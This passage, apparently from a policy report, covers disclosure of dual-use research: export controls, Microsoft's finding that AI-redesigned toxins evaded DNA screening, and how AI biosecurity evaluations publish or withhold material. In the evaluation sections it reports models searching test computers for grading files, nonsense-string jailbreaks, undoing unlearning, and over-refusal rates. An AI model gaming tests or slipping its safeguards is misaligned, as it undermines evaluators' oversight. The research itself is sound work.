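Both exemptions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, so nobody has to keep a register of approved people, and a researcher can send a warning the same day. A spyware company gains nothing, because its customers do not buy flaws to repair them. But the exemptions do not obviously cover sending an unpublished method to a colleague abroad who wants to study it and is not responsible for a repair. They would also be hard to copy for bird flu, which has no manufacturer to warn.

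BIS issued a rule adopting the revised control in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters send many items that remain controlled to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and restricts exports to government users in a longer list of countries, including China. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission.

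Microsoft objected that a researcher may not know whether a foreign collaborator is acting for a government. BIS kept the restriction in the final version in May 2022, so someone working with Chinese specialists still has to find out who employs them and for what purpose. The same control list entries later mattered to people who test AI models' hacking skills.

### AI-designed proteins that screening missed

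Microsoft's scientists used the security researchers' approach when they found a biosecurity flaw. Laboratories that want a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Since about 2010, many of these companies have checked both the customer and the sequence. Their software generally looks for similarity to known toxin and pathogen sequences.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but evaded screening software. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that they generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin, and that two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test the versions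 with their screening systems. Up to 100% of the versions escaped detection, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025).

Wittmann and Horvitz wrote up the result in an internal report dated 27 October 2023. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a biosecurity official from the National Security Council came to the workshop carrying the paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

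### The quiet repair

The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, thought that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included. Excluding them, he says in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, would be like building a door after they had already come in. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, who handle flaws that attackers could exploit before a fix exists. On their advice, the team set up an emergency response group like those used for serious software flaws.

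Wittmann said the major screening companies had a first repair within a week or two. But a repair that caught altered ricin might fail on other proteins, so the team enlarged the test to 72 proteins. Ten came from viruses, and the other 62 were toxins, chosen because they were under export controls or raised similar concerns. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked on the tests and repairs in confidence for ten months.

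Around July 2024 they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the updated software. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium and took part in the project, said members were grateful for a solution along with the warning. A cautious preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, made the flaw public in December 2024. The fuller paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

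In the expanded test, the team produced roughly 76,000 altered versions of the 72 proteins. The original software flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many altered versions, while the repaired software missed about 3%, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The developers concentrated on the versions most likely to still work, according to computer predictions.

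These figures measure detection and are little help in judging how dangerous the flaw had been. The team made no proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions would have been toxic. Diggans said that "close to zero" people had ever tried to order a malicious protein. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current AI tools may not be good enough to alter a protein so that it evades the repaired software and still works.

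Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues then ran a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), checking whether four repaired tools could recognise the altered sequences when an order contained only short pieces of them. Two tools did well without any change, and new versions of the other two improved. But all four still rely on resemblance to known proteins. This kind of screening will fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, and no tool that judges a sequence by its likely function is ready for everyday use.

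### Three tiers of withheld data

The team spent longer deciding what to publish than repairing the flaw. Wittmann said they wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others feared giving attackers a head start.

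*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, The Tech reports. Horvitz recalled that the reviewers asked for sensitive details the team had withheld. The team then proposed to publish more in the paper and let a third party control access to the rest.

The third party is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva that began work in 2024 and also provides free screening software. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the paper's authors. She said they asked of each item whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was for someone who set up the open-source tools alone. This allowed them to publish a good deal that the preprint had left out. They put the remaining material into three tiers, in rising order of concern:

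- the altered protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged
- the code for the whole process.

A sequence alone shows what the AI tool produced. The record also shows which sequences got past the defences, much as grades on a model's transcript show which parts to believe.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Alexanian said most people should be able to get the data if they have a reason for wanting it and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone IBBIS turns down receives the reasons and can contest them.

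Under the plan, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

IBBIS did the job that no agency would take on in 2012, but its task was easier. The companies had already closed the gap, so there was time to spend more than a year on the details, whereas flu experts had called the H5N1 findings urgent. The withheld files are also in private hands, which keeps them out of reach of most freedom of information requests. The 2026 study suggests how scientists can publish new work based on restricted data, since its authors placed their own sensitive data with IBBIS too. They were largely the same team, however, so an unconnected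 group doing this would be a better test. The confidentiality terms are enforced by contract, which may not deter someone determined to leak the files.

Approval from IBBIS does not replace an export licence. Under the EAR, a decision to withhold research results can bring them under control, and sending files from the United States to Geneva is an export. The altered sequences may fall outside the definition of controlled technology, since nobody has shown that they produce a working toxin. But many of the original proteins are on control lists, and the code might be treated differently from the sequences. Microsoft's description of the scheme covers identity, purpose and confidentiality but doesn't mention export licences. An American scientist would still have to check whether passing approved files to a foreign colleague requires a licence.

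### Objections to gatekeepers

Some scientists object that restricted papers are hard to verify. They objected more strongly in 2024, when *Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. A commentator in Undark, a science magazine, asked how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so, and accused the journal of making an exception for a large company. IBBIS partly answers this objection, because vetted scientists can get the code and repeat the work, but readers who don't qualify still have to trust those scientists.

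Others worry about who will qualify. *The time window before biological AI spreads* discusses a later programme in which OpenAI gives selected developers and government partners access to AI tools for biological defence. It warns that defining trust narrowly would favour people who already have prestige and government connections, and proposes judging applicants by their role, competence and accountability. On that basis, a diagnostic laboratory in a region prone to outbreaks would have a strong claim. Alexanian would presume that applicants should get in and be open about the grounds for refusal. That is fairer than a private list of contacts, but a scientist without a well-known employer still has more to explain. The scheme also depends on an organisation that Microsoft funds and whose technical lead helped write the paper, so an outside check on its refusals would be useful.

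Managed access also provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool, as Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Pure secrecy lacks this benefit, and a public download leaves no record of use.

Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises proposals for restricting biological data and AI tools but asks how such controls would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Committee review is tolerable when a fix for the flaw already exists, but it would be much harder to defend when thousands of laboratories need the same data at once. The IBBIS scheme has not faced that situation.

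The repair may also not last. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expects that defenders will have to retreat from DNA orders as a choke point and look for others, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*. Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the paper's authors, accepts that "this isn't a one-and-done thing", and Diggans wants a similar study every six months. At that pace, decisions about disclosure would have to be made in weeks rather than years.

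Few institutions are ready to decide that fast. A working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, finds that many have no systematic way to judge whether to disclose a biosecurity finding. Funders could make researchers consider the question earlier. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* tells funders of life science research to check that applicants have a plan for handling sensitive information before publication. But it does not cover AI-enabled biological design, for which separate guidance is still to come.

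## What AI evaluators publish and what they withhold, from 2024 onwards

Microsoft's team spent well over a year deciding how to release one set of risky files. People who test AI models face a similar decision with every test they build, and since 2024 they have made quite different choices, even within biology.

### A public test made of stand-in questions

In early 2024 companies and governments kept most of their tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers could not use them to check models or develop safeguards. In response, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations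 checked each one. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop.

WMDP uses proxy questions, which test for knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge without being especially dangerous itself. It starts with a threat model for each field, then asks about facts that an attacker would have to learn first, or that are closely related to something more dangerous or form part of it. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model could combine these facts to cause harm.

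The WMDP team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. The cyber questions, more than half of the total, did not get this extra check. Outside lawyers then assessed the publication under the ITAR and the EAR. The project's web page, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes the result as close adherence to US export law. Li and colleagues do not explain how the lawyers treated particular kinds of question, so another team could copy the steps but would have to work out the legal reasoning itself.

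The filtering removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check whether the public questions were good stand-ins. A small open model scored about the same on both sets. When the team applied "unlearning", a technique that tries to remove a subject from a trained model, the model's scores on both sets fell together. This is encouraging evidence that a safe test can track a dangerous one, but it comes from one small model and covers only biology.

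WMDP is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI developer Reflection, gives chemistry scores for Beam and other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The scores range from 58.6% to 78.2%, so the test still separates models. Beam scored 62.4%, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4 in 2024. However, the questions have been on the internet for more than two years, so a high score may now partly reflect memorization of the test.

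### A private test of laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, took the opposite approach with its Virology Capabilities Test. It described the test publicly in April 2025 but keeps the questions private and supplies them to developers who want to test a model. The questions ask what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. In 1982, the Corson panel thought people learned similar practical know-how mostly by working side by side. The writers left explicitly hazardous material out of even the private questions.

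The current version has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Lucky guesses are therefore rare. If a question has *k* statements and a model marks each one true or false at random, its chance of a perfect answer is

1 / 2^*k*,

which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten.

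Virology experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions without images. Reflection ran those questions on 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52% each. SecureBio's newer test has 100 questions on human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models beat the experts on that test as well, with scores between 48.3% and 61%. Answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying one out, so these results show that the models have expert knowledge but not that a novice could use it successfully.

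### Requests sorted by risk

The two tests above measure what a model knows. SecureBio's BioTIER measures what a model is willing to tell an ordinary user. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 requests written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Every request went through three rounds of expert review and needed their agreement. The team sorted them into three sets:

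- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 requests for the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give to general users. Only people testing safeguards should get answers, after extra vetting.
- **Biomedical DURC** has 149 requests about "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse general users but could answer verified scientists.
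- **Related Biology** has 144 harmless requests, some on sensitive-sounding subjects, which models should always answer.

The third set identifies models that achieve safety by refusing too much. The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most, answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests, while most models answered more than 98%. BioTIER does not check whether the answers to dangerous requests were correct, so a low refusal rate shows poor safeguards but not how much a model actually helps.

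SecureBio also varies what it discloses by audience. It publishes the test's structure and a tracker of refusal rates, and it gives the requests to people who ask for them for legitimate model testing. Marshall and colleagues do not disclose the subject of one theme, which they call "CA-1". That theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous requests that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every request in it. Developers need to know the subject to fix the problem, but the public can learn that the gap exists without knowing what it is about.

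### What company and government reports include

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model works and what tests found. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gave scores on chemical and biological tests and some description of the method. None included an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or specified a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

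The omissions differed from one model card to the next. Google gave error ranges for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert results from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or planning. Some of these gaps have little to do with security. An attacker learns nothing new from a human score that is already in print, so haste or habit seems a likelier reason for leaving it out.

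System cards from 2026 still report a risk category as the main conclusion. Marshall and colleagues summarise several of them. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but placed it below the company's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Readers can learn from these ratings which precautions a company thinks it needs, but they cannot easily compare ratings between companies because each company defines its own levels.

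Reflection's report on Beam describes much more of the method. For most biology tests, it gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the number of runs, the length limits and how well experts did, but the questions stay private. It explains that scores on a test of evading DNA screening depended on whether a model chose a strategy that the graders recognised, but it does not name the strategies. For cybersecurity, Reflection used 50 private hacking exercises from the company Irregular, and the report gives the number at each level of difficulty and roughly how Beam did. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy exercises and failed the only one at expert level.

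Evaluators disclose the least about nuclear tests. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 mentions evaluations with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons but does not publish their results. A detailed answer key to a nuclear test could be Restricted Data under US atomic energy law. Reflection's report rates biological, chemical and cyber risks and the risk of losing control of a model, but has no nuclear category.

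UK AISI also shares its methods but not its questions. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified models only by colour names and left out its expert-written chemistry and biology questions. The colour names let readers see how capable models were becoming without learning which one to choose. UK AISI does publicly release Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and both SecureBio and Reflection have built evaluations on it.

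### A standard for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, written with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how it was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's ability, the scores, the comparison with human performance and the conclusions. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The score measures only whether a report tells readers enough to judge the test, so a report on a badly designed test can score well if it describes the test fully.

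STREAM asks for at least one example question and answer, but lets evaluators redact the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues' sample hides the organism, the modification and the steps, but shows the task's structure, the length of each hidden passage and how hard the question is compared with others. Readers can then tell whether the task is demanding or just a quiz, without learning how to do it.

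If even this would reveal too much, the evaluator can give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about it in the report. STREAM then treats the detail as reported. This works only if readers trust the body and it has the expertise and time to check the detail. Government testers often work under tight deadlines before a model's release, so they could issue a statement after little or no checking.

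The spring 2025 cards scored fairly badly against STREAM. OpenAI's best-reported test met at least in part 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. The companies published those cards before STREAM existed, so the scores do not show that they ignored it. The three scorers had also helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered objections before finishing. Their most useful finding is that 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly by some company, so most of what STREAM asks for is evidently safe enough for at least one developer to publish.

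### Reasons to withhold a test

People can learn about a subject from the answer keys to its tests. A list of letters for multiple-choice questions reveals very little, but a rubric for grading longer answers has to explain what is correct and what common mistakes look like. SecureBio's hardest general biology test has such a rubric for each of its 96 questions. A similar rubric for a weapons test would be a set of expert corrections.

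Questions published without answers can still show readers what to look into. WMDP reports how many questions it has in each category, despite some risk of this kind. A list of the exact sticking points would be much more useful to a novice than broad headings such as "synthesis", which are already widely known.

Keeping tests private also helps keep them out of training data. Irregular has not published its exercises, so Beam could not have solved them from memory. Models may also look for the answers during a test. Reflection found that Beam and Inkling 1T searched their test computers for files that might contain grading instructions. The models found nothing useful, but evaluators now have to hide the answer key from the model as well as from the public.

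A test of safeguards carries an additional risk. The dangerous requests in BioTIER are labelled to show which ones a model should refuse, and someone could rephrase them until a model answered. Refusal rates for named models are also an attention hazard, because they show attackers which models to try first. However, Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker who tried a few models at random would soon find a permissive one, so the tracker probably reveals little to attackers, and it puts pressure on the developers whose models do worst.

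### Reasons to share it

Outsiders who repeat a test can find errors that its users miss and that can't be found from the published scores alone. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported 59% on the virology test, the same as for the older o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which a model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, hiding a real increase in dangerous knowledge.

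Thresholds also need a shared test. All three companies in Reed and colleagues' comparison reported a result on some version of the virology test, but a government could not have set one limit for all of them, because the same model scored 59% in one format and 44% in another. Refusal results can also change over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of BioTIER's dangerous requests when SecureBio first tested it and 73.5% on 2 July 2026, after changes to its safeguards. Two countries that tested it a few months apart could reach opposite conclusions unless they knew each other's dates and methods.

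Countries with few specialists have the most to gain from shared evaluations. An institute that cannot recruit 15 biologists or spend $200,000 on questions can still run a good test that someone else built. It may also find things the builders did not look for. For example, BioTIER does not yet cover requests in languages other than English, so local testers could check whether a model that refuses a request in English answers it in their own language. But they may find it hard to get access, because SecureBio offers the data behind its paper to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, which a new institute does not have.

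### Can evaluators separate what defenders need from what attackers need?

If evaluators can separate the part of a file that a defender needs from the part that an attacker needs, they should publish the first and withhold the second. The table applies this test to the main products of an evaluation.

| Material | What a defender needs | What helps an attacker | Can evaluators separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
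| Scores | Totals, error ranges, experts' scores | Details of where a named model is strong or its safeguards weak | Usually |
| Procedures | Number of questions, scoring rules, number of runs | Very little | Yes |
| Questions | A fair idea of subject and difficulty | The exact steps that experts consider hard | Partly, with proxies or redacted examples |
| Answer keys | Reliable marking | The explanations behind the marks | Partly, if someone else does the marking |
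| Transcripts | Evidence that the marking is right | The harmful help itself | Seldom |
| Elicitation methods | Enough detail to reach the same score | The same detail | Rarely |

The owner of a test can share it without the answer key by scoring a model's answers and returning only the total. The owner would need to limit the number of attempts, because a user could otherwise work out the key by changing one answer at a time and watching the total.

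Transcripts are harder to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold. Li and colleagues printed strings of nonsense text that made an open model answer two requests it had refused, but cut off each answer after a line or so. The excerpts were enough to prove that the attack worked but would not settle a dispute about whether an answer was accurate, because a reader has to see the advice to check it. Evaluators cannot separate the useful text from the dangerous text in such cases, because a defender and an attacker want the same passage.

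Evaluators can safely publish how much effort they put into elicitation, as Reflection does when it reports the tools, time limits and number of attempts. But they cannot split the prompt or training recipe that raised the score into a part to publish and a part to withhold, because an honest tester and an attacker would both need all of it.

Leaving dangerous details out of a test can also make it less accurate. Reflection ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus, half of them with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. Outside experts graded the plans on 14 points. They left several key points off the list so that the grading sheet would not be an information hazard. A plan could therefore get full marks and still fail because of something the list omitted. This probably did not matter here, since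 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, but with a more capable model the omissions could hide the difference between a workable plan and an unworkable one.

Evaluators who cannot separate what is safe to publish from what is not can still choose who receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that companies should give details of how they train models only to governments. Test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers who contributed information of their own, which gives companies a reason to join. A country without a leading AI company would have to rely on its government or on independent experts, whom the proposal requires to have very good information security. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since describing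 a safeguard also describes how the model works.

### Little evidence of harm from released tests

Very little measured evidence shows that releasing evaluation material raises anyone's real capability. In the closest result, Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a small open model, then trained it further on the hacking-related text they had collected to guide the removal. The model's scores on the cyber questions recovered, so a focused collection of text can undo a safeguard. But the text came from public websites, the model had known the subject before, and the team measured multiple-choice answers rather than attacks. They also trained the model on the supporting text, not on the questions and answers themselves.

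A randomised trial cited by Marshall and colleagues gives an indirect reason to doubt that a leaked quiz would help much. Novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, though people with AI help seemed to do better on some steps. If a model that answers follow-up questions gives a novice so little measurable help, a fixed list of questions should give less. This reasoning does not apply to a skilled attacker, who might need only one missing fact, or to elicitation methods, which could unlock help from models much stronger than those in the trial.

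Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by training one copy of a model on WMDP's public questions and answers, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on the 122 private questions. A gain on the private set would suggest that the public test teaches dangerous knowledge and not just its own answers. Until someone publishes such a result, the case for withholding answer keys rests on plausible reasoning about rare but very large harms. The case for publishing procedures is much stronger, because examples such as o3 show the benefit and nobody has described a serious way to misuse the number of questions in a test.

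### Grading biological data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI training data that could offer a middle way. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them. The vast majority of data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on properties such as which animals a virus can infect, and level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms. The controls become stricter at each level and would apply only to new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. Governments would lift them for a pathogen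 causing a major outbreak.

The evidence that training data matters is stronger than the evidence that evaluation data does. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training and found that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting other such sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models could learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequence data alone. Some models already use only such data to predict how well a virus will do.

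For the most sensitive levels, they recommend trusted research environments. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and they can take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England and Wales already study patient records this way. An evaluation dataset could be kept in a similar environment, so that visiting testers could take away scores but not questions. Its owner could also plant decoy questions, which would reveal a leak if they turned up elsewhere. SecureBio's hold-out set for BioTIER can also help detect leaks, because a model that does much better on the circulated requests than on the hidden ones has probably seen the circulated ones before.

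Protecting evaluation data is more complicated than protecting patient records because the model is usually secret too. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question during the test and could keep a copy. Special hardware can hide data from a computer's operators, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that few academic researchers have access to it and that hiding sensitive data throughout a project may be impossible.

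The levels would also need changing, because they rank data by what a model could learn from it, and people can learn from an evaluation file directly. A one-line note that a certain prompt defeats a popular model's safeguards would be very useful to an attacker, even though it would be almost useless as training data. A scale for evaluation files would have to account for what both models and people could learn. Like the outbreak rule, it would also have to say when restrictions end, for example once a developer has fixed the weakness. It would not settle whether a foreign tester needs an export licence to read the questions.

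## When evaluation material is a controlled export: the legal question raised in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to ease export rules for safety testing. Five weeks later, three lawyers argued that a company can break US export law by testing its own model in its own office if a foreign colleague sees a file containing controlled information. This can happen, but it affects fewer files and people than it first seems, because the rules are lenient towards close allies on much of biology and cybersecurity. Raw transcripts are the hardest files to judge because nobody knows in advance what a model will write.

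### OpenAI's request and the lawyers' argument

In September 2025 the White House science office (OSTP, 2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. OpenAI replied on 27 October in a letter from Christopher Lehane, its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025). The letter was mostly about electricity, factories and jobs, but in one short passage OpenAI asked BIS and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that runs the ITAR, to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work, or to confirm that companies do not need any. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and "other sensitive domains". OpenAI wanted vetted staff to do this work without waiting for individual licences.

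OpenAI's letter gives no example of a test that export law delayed or stopped, and the company was asking for lighter regulation on many other subjects at the same time. The letter shows that OpenAI saw a legal risk, but it is weak evidence that safety testing had suffered.

In December 2025, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel set out the legal argument in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, a Lawfare article that draws on a longer white paper. Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department lawyers who work at the Law Reform Institute.

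Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. A biological evaluation produces unpublished information about dangerous pathogens, and some of it may be controlled technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR. Showing controlled information to a foreign expert is an export, even inside the United States. Getting permission can take a month or more, but companies under competitive pressure try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American testers and lose expertise, or use foreign experts without permission and risk heavy penalties.

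The problem can arise several times in one evaluation. A Canadian employee may write prompts about making ricin, an outside firm may send its test methods to a British colleague, and a European academic may read the final report. Each exchange might need its own permission, perhaps from a different agency. Fixing the model's safeguards afterwards could involve more such exchanges.

The deemed export rule is well established, so the argument depends mainly on how much of the material is controlled and how often a controlled file needs a licence. Both differ a good deal between biology, nuclear weapons and hacking.

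### No public answer from either agency

By early December 2026, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the State Department seems to have answered this question publicly. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bureau's work up to June 2026, lists no guidance on AI evaluations. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the survey also omits the licence requirement that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June. The summary of a long rule on advanced chips that BIS issued in November does not mention evaluations either. That rule formally rescinded a 2025 regulation that would have controlled some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but was never enforced.

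The agencies may have privately given individual companies licences or advice, but that does not help a university or a small testing firm that faces the same question.

Miller & Chevalier also report that BIS processed licence applications more slowly, on average, during 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. A company that planned for a one-month wait may have waited longer.

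### Biology and chemistry

The Commerce Control List names particular pathogens and toxins, and a separate entry covers technology for making them. Bloomfield and colleagues give examples of such technology, including unpublished information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 flu virus or ricin. An answer key that explains how to produce one of these could therefore be controlled technology. A question about ordinary laboratory technique or an unlisted pathogen probably is not.

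Export control lists identify items by technical specification, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains in a study of how the lists apply to AI. A company that organises its tests by capability may have to check its dataset question by question to find out which parts are on a list.

Sending a controlled file to a close ally may not require a licence. BIS requires none for certain biological technologies going to members of the Australia Group, which include Britain, Canada and every EU country. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this may be enough for companies whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. The foreign experts in most of their examples come from there, so under the EAR the problem they describe is narrower than their examples suggest. The EAR cause more trouble for specialists from countries outside the group, such as Singapore or South Africa.

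A government tester may also qualify for Licence Exception GOV. It lets a US company send controlled technology to a foreign ministry or agency that works with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The material must be for that government's official use.

The ITAR are much stricter. They cover biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, chemical warfare agents such as nerve gases, and the related technical data. Almost any transfer of this data to a foreign person needs State Department approval. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might be an export. The ITAR do not cover general scientific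 principles or public domain information, but a company's confidential test results are usually neither.

For an allied expert, the law distinguishes most sharply between growing a dangerous organism and turning it into a weapon. A thorough evaluation is likely to cover both, because testers want to know whether a model can help at every stage. A company could put the weaponisation questions in a separate file that only Americans handle. Its foreign experts could then do most of the work, but they could not check the part of the test where a mistake might matter most.

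### Nuclear weapons

Export licences matter less in evaluations of nuclear capabilities, because the most sensitive material is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who produced it. A company cannot remove that restriction by publishing the data or getting a licence from BIS. The Energy Department has separate rules, known as Part 810, for sharing unclassified nuclear technology with foreigners.

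These rules make it hard for a company to write a realistic nuclear test. An expert with a security clearance could not put secret answers in an ordinary company file, and an expert without one might reconstruct a secret by accident. A model could in principle also reconstruct one by accident. No court has decided whether text from an AI model can be Restricted Data, but the definition depends on the subject of the data, so arguing that a machine wrote the text would be a weak defence.

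In practice, the US government does much of this testing itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency's experts gave the company a list of warning signs that it could use without having the underlying secrets.

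This arrangement keeps the answer key inside the government and gives the company enough information to improve its safeguards. But a foreign tester cannot check the result, and the public has to trust two parties with an interest in saying the safeguards work.

### Hacking exercises

The main rule for cyber tests is the export control on intrusion software, which security researchers disputed for years. An exercise that asks a model to break into a dummy machine is unlikely to reveal much controlled technology, but a worked solution might if it explains how to write new attack code. The tools that let a model plan and run an attack might themselves count as a controlled system.

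Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's output could be controlled too. If a hacking tool is a listed item, the EAR's definition of technology arguably includes model output that explains how to build or use the tool.

The exemptions won during the earlier dispute help evaluators in some cases. If a model finds a real flaw in a German company's product, the exemption for vulnerability disclosure allows the evaluator to tell the company. That exemption does not clearly cover sending the same finding to another AI tester, although many such files can still go to allied countries under the licence exception for cybersecurity exports.

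### Weapons programmes and help from US persons

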